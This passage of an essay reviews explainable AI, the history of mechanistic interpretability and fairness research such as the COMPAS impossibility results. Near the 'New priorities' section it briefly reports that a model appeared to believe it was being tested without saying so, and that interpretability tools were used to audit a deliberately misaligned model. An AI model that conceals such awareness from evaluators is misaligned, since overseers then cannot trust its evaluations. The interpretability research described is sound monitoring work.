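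Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method. They also recommend testing methods on artificial data, where researchers know the right answer because they built it in. Nauta and colleagues found 18 papers that had already used artificial data in this way.

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, proposes causality as a different foundation for XAI. He observes that the field has so many reviews that researchers now write "surveys of surveys", and argues that researchers lack consensus because they have neglected causes. In his view, a correct explanation agrees with the true causal model of the system, which would include facts such as the effect of ageing on raising blood pressure. He proves that this model would be enough to answer six basic questions about data, models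 and decisions, and that no incorrect causal model could answer them all.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because Karimi assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He also concedes that people rarely know the true causal model, so his proposal replaces one hard problem with another. He thinks having a clear target is still better. That seems reasonable for questions about disease or discrimination, but a programmer looking for a bug may not need a causal model of the world.

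Moshkovitz and colleagues put more emphasis on users, and want each paper to specify who will use an explanation and for what purpose. So there is fair agreement in 2026 that XAI needs better definitions, but much less on what to define. The field could end up with competing foundations as well as competing methods.

The XAI label may have made the confusion worse. Jacovi's large collection of papers suggested that the label made research easier to find, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that people mistakenly treated the older field of interpretable models, which need no separate explanation, as part of "XAI". The survey adds that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which made the literature hard to follow even for the survey's authors.

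### Can useful methods come before good tests?

The best evidence in XAI's favour is that people use its methods and say they help. Lundberg and Lee released SHAP as free software, and researchers in fields as distant as kidney medicine have used it. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used XAI methods, and 26 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, while only one said they had not helped at all.

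In the same survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either had not checked or had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Eighteen chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while only ten mentioned rigorous research. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found XAI useful may have been more likely to respond. They describe the group as researchers and practitioners, but 24 of the 34 worked in universities and only six in industry.

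The respondents had not settled on a few tools either. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Some of this variety is probably justified, since a method for images may be useless for spreadsheets. But eight of the 34 said they had not known which method to choose.

Research has meanwhile shifted away from feature attribution. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Of the newer papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues studied, only 18% were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, compared with 31% about concept-based explanations and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside a network. Criticism of attribution may have contributed to this shift, but so may the arrival of large language models. Researchers seem to have moved to newer methods without answering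 the older questions about testing.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had, so they reject the possible defence that XAI is developing as machine learning usually does. Machine learning researchers found network designs and training methods that worked long before anyone had a good theory of why, and they came to agree on them because of the results. If a new network made fewer mistakes on a shared set of images, everyone could see that it was better. XAI has no equivalent, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list "what is the 'Imagenet' for XAI research?" among the field's open problems.

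I find this reply mostly convincing, though SHAP is a partial exception. LIME's inventors chose their weights by judgement, and about a year later Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would satisfy a clear set of conditions, so a useful method did come before the theory. But the theory established that the scores are consistent with one another, and they can still mislead people, as the blood pressure example shows.

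Clear evidence may be easier to get for narrower tasks, such as finding faults in a model. Stefanowski describes a project in which image models kept misclassifying people who wore neckties as not smiling. Saliency maps helped the researchers detect the problem, and measures of fairness improved after the researchers made the models "unlearn" the association. Comparing error rates for people with and without neckties would have revealed the same bias, but only if someone had thought to check neckties. Researchers could build a common test for this task by planting known faults in models and measuring how often people find them with each explanation method and with none.

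## What changed when interpretability research was called mechanistic?

Unlike LIME and SHAP, mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behavior by its internal mechanisms. The name dates from 2020, and over the next few years many new researchers and a good deal of money entered the field under that name. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of neural networks since at least 2016, but many of the newcomers did not know their work. The newcomers repeated some of the older methods and met the same criticisms, though they also made discoveries of their own. By 2026, members of both groups were writing papers together and using the same benchmark.

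### One name, four meanings

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest history of the name "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah coined it for a series of blog posts about image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. At the time, most researchers explained such networks with saliency maps, which were losing credibility, partly because of the sanity checks. Olah wanted a different name for the study of circuits, groups of connected parts inside a network that together do one job. For example, some neurons detect curves, and later neurons combine them into more complex shapes.

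This was new in computer vision. But several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where an interpretability research community already existed. That community's workshop on natural language processing (NLP), BlackboxNLP, drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups when it first met in 2018, according to *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019).

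The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and joined because they feared that powerful AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publishing it in case it sped up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this second community existed.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that "mechanistic interpretability" had acquired by 2024. The table applies them to three imaginary studies. In the first, NLP researchers in 2019 switch off a neuron in a translation system and find that the system starts getting verb tenses wrong. In the second, an AI safety researcher in 2023 posts on a forum that a model's internal numbers differ between true and false statements, without testing whether the model uses the difference. In the third, a company runs LIME on its spam filter.

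| Meaning | Translation neuron | Forum post | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical: describes anything inside a network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic community | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural: any research on interpreting AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow technical meaning best fits the words "mechanistic interpretability", but the narrow cultural one explains some otherwise puzzling choices about what counts as mechanistic. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote that the field "feels distinct" and referred to its culture and taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.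 Nanda credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classified that paper as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to NLP and causality research from 2020.

### Probes and lenses

Suppose researchers want to know if a language model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run the model on several thousand sentences and record the activations at one layer, which are the numbers the model calculates there. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell singular from plural using only those numbers. If the probe gets 95% of new sentences right, the layer contains the information in some form.

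NLP researchers used probes a lot in the late 2010s and found two serious problems. A probe may learn a distinction itself rather than read it from the model's activations, so 95% accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents that distinction. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's activations. A model may also contain information without using it. Researchers responded with simpler probes and better baselines. They also began deleting the information from the activations to see whether the model's predictions changed.

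The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. A language model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations. Given "The capital of France is", a middle layer might yield "city" and a later one "Paris". This improved on probes because it doesn't train a new classifier, which could learn the task by itself. However, finding "Paris" at a middle layer doesn't establish that the model used it to reach its answer. Critics raised this objection to the logit lens, as they had to probes, and raised it again when mechanistic researchers trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones.

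More recent lenses do build on one another. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how changes at a middle layer would affect the output, averaged over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a successor that drops the noisiest parts of that average. Like another lens before it, the successor also uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This is a saliency method, even though Olah had coined "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from such methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code but ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

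### From neurons to sparse autoencoders and back

NLP researchers had also linked single neurons to sentiment, grammar or particular words, and many had tested these links by changing a neuron's value and watching the output. The main difficulty was polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so switching it off would reveal little about how the network recognises cats.

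The mechanistic community took a particular interest in this problem. Its leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts. The popular remedy was a second network called a sparse autoencoder. For a layer with 1,000 neurons, the autoencoder might turn their activations into 10,000 new numbers, called features. It learns to keep almost all of these at zero while still reconstructing the original 1,000 activations. If this works, concepts such as cats and cars get separate features.

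*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, and some NLP researchers were using sparse encodings by 2018. Using it inside language models with billions of parameters was new, and researchers had managed this by mid-2024. An old criticism also returned, that a feature may be active whenever a text mentions cats and still have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers therefore need the same demanding causal tests that they needed for neurons.

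Sparse autoencoders then did badly in a direct comparison of methods for locating a chosen concept inside a model. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons at this task. The best method was trained on examples of the concept. This gave it an advantage over autoencoders, which aren't trained to find a particular concept, but plain neurons had no such help either and did at least as well as autoencoder features.

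In November 2026 some researchers went back to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a language model with 35 billion parameters for Goodfire, an interpretability company. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main part of the network, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model could use these to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a rough description might be enough. For example, if a neuron responds to Colorado, it isn't hard to tell a passage about Denver from a random one.

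Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that flaws in the early image network's design, rather than superposition, made its neurons hard to interpret. Nearly all the neurons in its last layer were hard to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of them were easy. Cammarata presents the general theory as a working hypothesis. The Information called the research controversial in the title of its article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

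If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years untangling networks that they could have studied directly, and giving up that approach would be a good example of a field correcting itself. Researchers haven't given it up yet. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the premise that models use superposition.

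### Was it reinvention?

NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were repeating their work. One joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Another, Yonatan Belinkov, objected that a paper on controlling language models had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022. I find this omission more persuasive than the complaints, because a student who relied on such a guide would have missed most of the debate about probes.

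Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and their evidence is a historical narrative supported by social media posts. They sorted papers into the two communities by the authors' backgrounds and networks, which involves some judgement. But they consulted Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making the field popular. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different account. He says the conventional view for decades was that nobody could understand these models, and that Olah was one of the first to try systematically. Amodei admits that working at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has influenced him.

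The charge of reinvention seems mostly fair for probes and only partly fair for neurons. It fails for induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. Given the sequence "A B A B A", a model can use two heads to predict "B". The first attaches to each item a record of the item before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find the "B" that came straight after an earlier "A", and copies it. NLP researchers had described what individual heads do, but this work explained how two heads interact, and it excited people in both communities. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how the model detects that the sequence repeats.

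The newcomers also brought money and people. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, granted millions of dollars, and a training programme called MATS brought in researchers from outside machine learning. But the older field was already growing. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading NLP conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared. Powerful language models would probably have drawn people to the subject whatever it was called.

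Nobody seems to have tested the charge of reinvention by counting citations. Mosbach and colleagues came closest when they analyzed a citation network of 185,384 papers. They found that most citations to interpretability papers came from other parts of NLP, and most of the 138 people they surveyed thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability research. But they measured the influence of this research on NLP as a whole, and didn't examine whether mechanistic researchers cited it.

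A citation count would depend heavily on the search terms, as the counts of responsible AI papers did. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched one database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They note that such searches miss blog posts and papers that don't use the term. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers at three venues in 2025. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a database of about 13,000 papers and blog posts, and reports that researchers often use different terms for closely related mechanisms. This is the jangle fallacy again, and a keyword count would miss many repeated findings because of it. A better test would sample mechanistic papers that use linear probes and check how many cite the earlier criticism of probing.

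The name probably did little to cause the split. If Olah had called the work "circuit analysis", AI safety researchers would still have published it on their own forums, where NLP researchers wouldn't have seen it. The name may have done more to bring the communities together. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers adopting the term because students and funders were interested in it, and to show that they were part of the conversation.

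### A shared benchmark

Wiegreffe and Belinkov both worked with Mueller and colleagues on MIB, the benchmark that compared autoencoder features with neurons. It also tests methods for finding circuits. One task uses sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The researchers keep the proposed circuit running normally and replace everything outside it with values from a different sentence. They then measure *m*, the margin by which the model prefers the right name to the one that would suit the other sentence. The circuit's faithfulness is

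(*m* of the circuit − *m* with everything replaced) ÷ (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything replaced).

If the margin is 6 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced, and 4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, a kind of confusion the word also causes in explainable AI. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model answer correctly, while others wanted a circuit that behaves just like the model, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. One measures performance, where higher is better, and the other measures distance from the model's behavior, where 0 is best. Suppose a method leaves out every part that pulls the model towards the wrong answer, and scores 1.5 at every size. It gets 1.5 for performance and 0.5 for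 distance. A method that copies the model perfectly gets 1 and 0, so each method is better on one score.

BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods. Several organisers and a member of one team had helped create MIB, but other entrants had not, so this is a small but real case of adoption. Arad and colleagues say that all the circuit-finding entries matched or beat the strongest earlier methods, but their own results are mixed. One entry did very well on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but on another model its distance score was 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best earlier method and 0.72 for choosing parts at random. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, so good scores may not carry over to the much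 larger models that companies sell.

Joint papers are another sign that the communities are merging. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and university NLP groups. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey with Barez and others, and it treats neural network research from as early as 1986 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. The survey at least gives newcomers a longer reading list than the guides that began in 2021.

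### New priorities

The name now covers a different disagreement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split between an ambitious camp that hopes to explain networks fully and a pragmatic camp that wants tools for particular problems. Two of the largest teams have moved towards the pragmatic side. Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team, which had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their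 output is a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

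The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could sound convincing and still be wrong, like a saliency map that outlines the bird. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. They also had AI agents try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents given the tool did better than agents using baseline methods. This comes close to the test with planted faults that explainable AI still needs, although the investigators were AI agents rather than people.

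## Did fairness, accountability and transparency research build on itself?

Fairness research produced theorems about which kinds of fairness can hold at the same time. Researchers proved the first theorems in 2016 and were still extending them in 2026. Experiments on methods for making models fairer have a weaker record, because many used the same few flawed datasets and prepared the data in different ways.

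### Measures of fairness that conflict

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both races, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

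Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using four quantities:

- the base rate (*p*): the share of a group who reoffend
- the positive predictive value (PPV): the share of people rated high risk who reoffend
- the false negative rate (FNR): the share of reoffenders rated low risk
- the false positive rate (FPR): the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk

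In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool rates *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them high risk. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 100 people, but the groups have different base rates.

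| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People in group A who won't reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B. The tool's designers can't remove this gap without making the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those base rates, equal predictive values and false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS rated a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders low-risk.

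Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a high or low rating. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders.

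Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. If reoffenders average *x* and non-reoffenders average *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* differs between the groups but *x* and *y* don't, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions (calibration, equal *x* and equal *y*) can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to scores from human judges as well as from software.

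### From a theorem to an equation

Later researchers worked out what is possible when some of the conditions fail. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) describes several of their results. In 2017, Pleiss and colleagues studied the trade-off between false positives and false negatives when calibration holds exactly. In 2020, Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates if the two requirements are enforced at different stages. In 2023, Bell and colleagues found that allowing small violations can make several criteria achievable in practice.

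Elzayn and Goldin then derived an equation that holds for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of non-reoffenders).

Miscalibration is how much the meaning of the same score differs between the two groups. Imbalance is how much scores differ among people with the same outcome. Both are weighted averages that give the most weight to where the groups overlap.

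In the example above, group A has 50 of the 70 reoffenders (71%) and 50 of the 130 non-reoffenders (38%), a difference of 0.33. Across both groups, 80% of the people rated high risk reoffend, as do 11% of those rated low risk. Treating these two percentages as the tool's predictions gives a mean squared error of 0.118, so the total unfairness is 0.118 × 0.33, or 0.039. About 59% of it is miscalibration. A low-risk rating means a 20% chance of reoffending in group A but only 5% in group B, which is easy to miss when looking only at the high-risk ratings. The other 41% comes from the gap in false positive rates.

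The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly from the equation, because total unfairness can be zero only if the tool makes no errors or the base rates are equal. The equation also implies that a more accurate tool produces less total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin applied fairness methods to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total. But the total can be misleading, since unfairness in one direction cancels out unfairness in the other. The equation covers only two groups, and the impossibility does not always hold for predictions of a quantity such as income.

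This is a strong case of cumulative research because each step used the earlier definitions and made the result more general. The label deserves limited credit for those definitions because, as Chouldechova notes, calibration was already an accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing.

### Three popular datasets

The experimental work depends on public datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021 at seven conferences and a series of workshops. They documented more than 200 datasets. Three were far more popular than most, while over 100 appeared in only one article.

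| Dataset | Task | Articles | Some known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict whether an American earned over $50,000, using a 1994 survey | 118 | An artificial task; results depend heavily on the $50,000 threshold |
| COMPAS | Predict whether a defendant in Broward County will reoffend within two years | 81 | Records arrests instead of offences; clerical errors |
| German Credit | Predict whether a borrower will repay, using loans from 1973–75 | 35 | Wrong documentation; the borrower's sex is not recoverable |

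German Credit is the most troubling of the three. One code in the data covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, but the original documentation described each code as covering only one sex. Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as a protected attribute, so those papers were not really comparing men with women.

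Sharing a dataset helps researchers compare methods when they test them on the same people and the same task, because any difference in the results should then come from the methods. But two teams can use a dataset with the same name and still run different tests. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, only one kept the data as they were, 38 discarded some racial groups, and 20 merged groups.

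Simson and colleagues also found that nine papers using Bank Marketing, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's sales calls, prepared it in seven different ways. The versions differed, for example, in whether the protected attribute was age, job or marital status, and in where they divided old from young. Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

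Two papers could therefore report different best-performing methods on "Bank Marketing" and both be right. This is the jingle fallacy applied to a benchmark. Readers often can't detect it, because the model's inputs weren't clearly stated for half of the experiments that involved prediction, and the code was available for only 39% of the 280 uses.

A dataset can also mislead when everyone prepares it identically. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced Adult to the original census records and examined its income threshold of $50,000. In 1994, 76% of all Americans and 89% of women earned less than that, so a program that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. An ordinary model was 85% accurate overall but 93% accurate for women and 91% for Black people, so it seemed to work best for groups that models often serve badly. When Ding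 and colleagues varied the threshold, requiring the same rate of positive predictions across groups reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher who used only Adult might therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

### Replacements and corrections

Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a software package with newer census data and five prediction tasks: income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting. It lets researchers compare US states and years, and the effect of the same fairness method varied greatly from state to state.

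Folktables soon helped correct a large body of earlier work. In 2016 Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed postprocessing, a simple way to equalise error rates by training an ordinary model and then choosing a different cut-off score for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models, mostly on Folktables data, and found that postprocessing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested.

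Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often given the methods different starting models, so a new method could look better because it started from a better model. They had also made postprocessing equalise error rates between groups exactly, while the other methods only came close. If postprocessing has 80% accuracy with no gap in error rates, and another method has 82% with a three-point gap, it isn't clear which is better. Cruz and Hardt let postprocessing have the same gap as the other method and then compared their accuracies.

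Hardt helped create both the method and the datasets, so a replication by another group would be useful. The comparison included only five rival fairness methods, partly because few others had usable code, and it didn't cover images or text. But theory also supported the result, since the 2016 paper had proved that postprocessing is close to optimal when the starting model is close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt think researchers overlooked this.

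Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) also tried to standardise comparisons in *FFB*. They pointed out that earlier papers reported accuracies on Adult that differed by up to 17 percentage points, and blamed inconsistent data preparation. They ran 45,079 experiments with a common procedure. The best method, HSIC, penalises a model during training if its predictions depend statistically on the protected attribute. But they tested only methods that change how a model is trained, and none of their fairness methods appear in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. The two studies therefore cannot show whether HSIC is better than postprocessing.

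Han and colleagues also checked whether each dataset had enough bias for a fairness method to remove. Adult and COMPAS did, but three of the five Folktables tasks did not. This result depends on how bias is measured. On the employment task, a model gives men and women positive predictions at almost the same rate, but its score for unequal error rates is 10.8, not far below Adult's 14.2. Han and colleagues also advised against using German Credit, but they first calculated its results by "gender", four years after Grömping's correction.

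The largest collection so far is FairGround, which Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bias Begins with Data*. It has 44 datasets and software that prepares them in a documented way. Simson and colleagues trained 5,440 models using seven fairness methods and an ordinary baseline, and found that no method was consistently best. Many of the methods' effects were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

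FairGround's comparison includes postprocessing, but applies it to logistic regression, a simple kind of model, instead of the most accurate model available. Simson and colleagues cite Cruz and Hardt without making the same two corrections. They wanted to study how datasets affect results, so this may not matter much for their conclusions, but it means their rankings don't test Cruz and Hardt's claim. Other researchers have started to use the collection. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), a paper on how rejected applicants could get a different decision, uses 36 of the 44 datasets.

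### Old data in new papers

Fairness researchers now use Folktables alongside Adult, but it has not replaced Adult. Simson and colleagues checked fairness papers from two conferences in 2023 and found 13 uses of Adult, 10 of Folktables and 8 of COMPAS. Adult accounted for 20% of dataset uses, compared with 30% in the papers up to 2021, and COMPAS's share fell by half. The two samples cover different conferences and kinds of task, so these changes are approximate.

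Researchers were still using the old datasets in 2026. *FairRF* (2026) tests a method on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult and COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German Credit and 30 that used COMPAS, though a review like this also counts older work. Newer alternatives also appear, such as the Folktables income task in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025).

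Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. Elzayn and Goldin used all three popular datasets to check an equation that should hold on any data, so the datasets' faults hardly matter. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) chose German Credit partly because Fabris and colleagues had ranked it third in popularity, which is an odd use of a survey that questioned the dataset's value as a benchmark. But the paper acknowledges that the data is old and oversamples bad loans, and argues that these faults matter less for checking whether records match people's descriptions of themselves.

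*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) is less careful. It describes its datasets, which include Adult and COMPAS, as needing no further cleaning. They came from a software toolkit that had already processed them, so someone else had made the processing choices that can reverse a fairness ranking.

### Datasheets, model cards and audits

Better documentation might have prevented some of these mistakes. A datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, answers more than fifty questions about a dataset, including why its creators made it, how they collected the data and what it is suitable for. A model card is a shorter document that describes a trained model's intended uses and how well the model works for different groups.

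People other than the inventors have adopted both datasheets and model cards. Ding and colleagues wrote a datasheet for their census data, and Fabris and colleagues wrote datasheets for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Others have written datasheets for a set of chest X-rays and a large collection of books. Gipiškis and Kurasova based their evaluation cards for explainable AI on model cards.

These examples are evidence of adoption but not of how common or complete the documents are. Measuring that would require taking a random sample of datasets and models and counting how many have the documents and how many of the questions each document answers. Completeness is likely to be a problem because a full datasheet takes a lot of work. Fabris and colleagues wrote only three, and used a much shorter format for the full set of 226 datasets. Even a complete document doesn't help if nobody reads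 it, as the continued use of sex as a variable in German Credit illustrates.

Audits examine a system that is already in use. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS was very productive for research because it provoked the dispute that the theorems explained. But its data became a general benchmark, which it was not originally meant to be. In 2021, Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using COMPAS data to demonstrate new methods, because results presented without context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

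### Did formal measures narrow the subject?

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied the field's main conference in *Four Years of FAccT*. They coded the 224 papers and abstracts it published from 2018 to 2021 by topic, method and dataset, and used software to group papers by vocabulary and by citations. They also sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 replied.

Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, and accountability and transparency were each a topic in 26%. Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between social groups, and few were about whether the decision procedure was fair. Work on accountability mainly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and had little on regulation or enforcement. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 14 used Adult, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit.

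Survey respondents gave the conference an average rating of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing people to ideas from other disciplines. Several complained that its technical definitions of fairness were much narrower than those in law and politics and could be used by companies to justify existing practices. Some instead complained that the conference was hostile to engineers. One said the field had not settled what it meant by "AI" and "algorithm". The survey had a response rate of 6.5%, so these answers may not represent the community.

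The experiments provide better evidence of narrowing. Simson and colleagues found that none of the 36 datasets they examined recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health, but no paper used those as protected attributes. Of the 59 papers that used COMPAS and explained how they handled race, 53 reduced it to two groups. Simson and colleagues suspect this is partly because fairness methods are easier to design and compare with two groups.

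Formal measures can also make a problem with the data look like a mathematical necessity. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A researcher who applied Chouldechova's formula to these records would find an unavoidable conflict between measures of fairness, but the conflict would come from unequal policing.

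On the other hand, the field's best corrections depended on exact definitions. Because everyone agreed on what equal error rates were, Cruz and Hardt could show that newer methods had not beaten postprocessing. They could not have done this if researchers had claimed only that their methods delivered "justice". They also say their study offers nothing new on whether anyone should equalise error rates.

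The researchers who proved the theorems were similarly cautious. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the three conditions over the others, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Their results support part of the critics' case, since they prove that a court that buys better software must still choose between kinds of fairness, unless its predictions are perfect.

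It is harder to tell whether formal work crowded out other research. Laufer and colleagues found that accountability became more prominent every year from 2018 to 2021 and research from law, ethics and the social sciences also grew. Formal fairness research made up a large share of the early conference, but the field still broadened.

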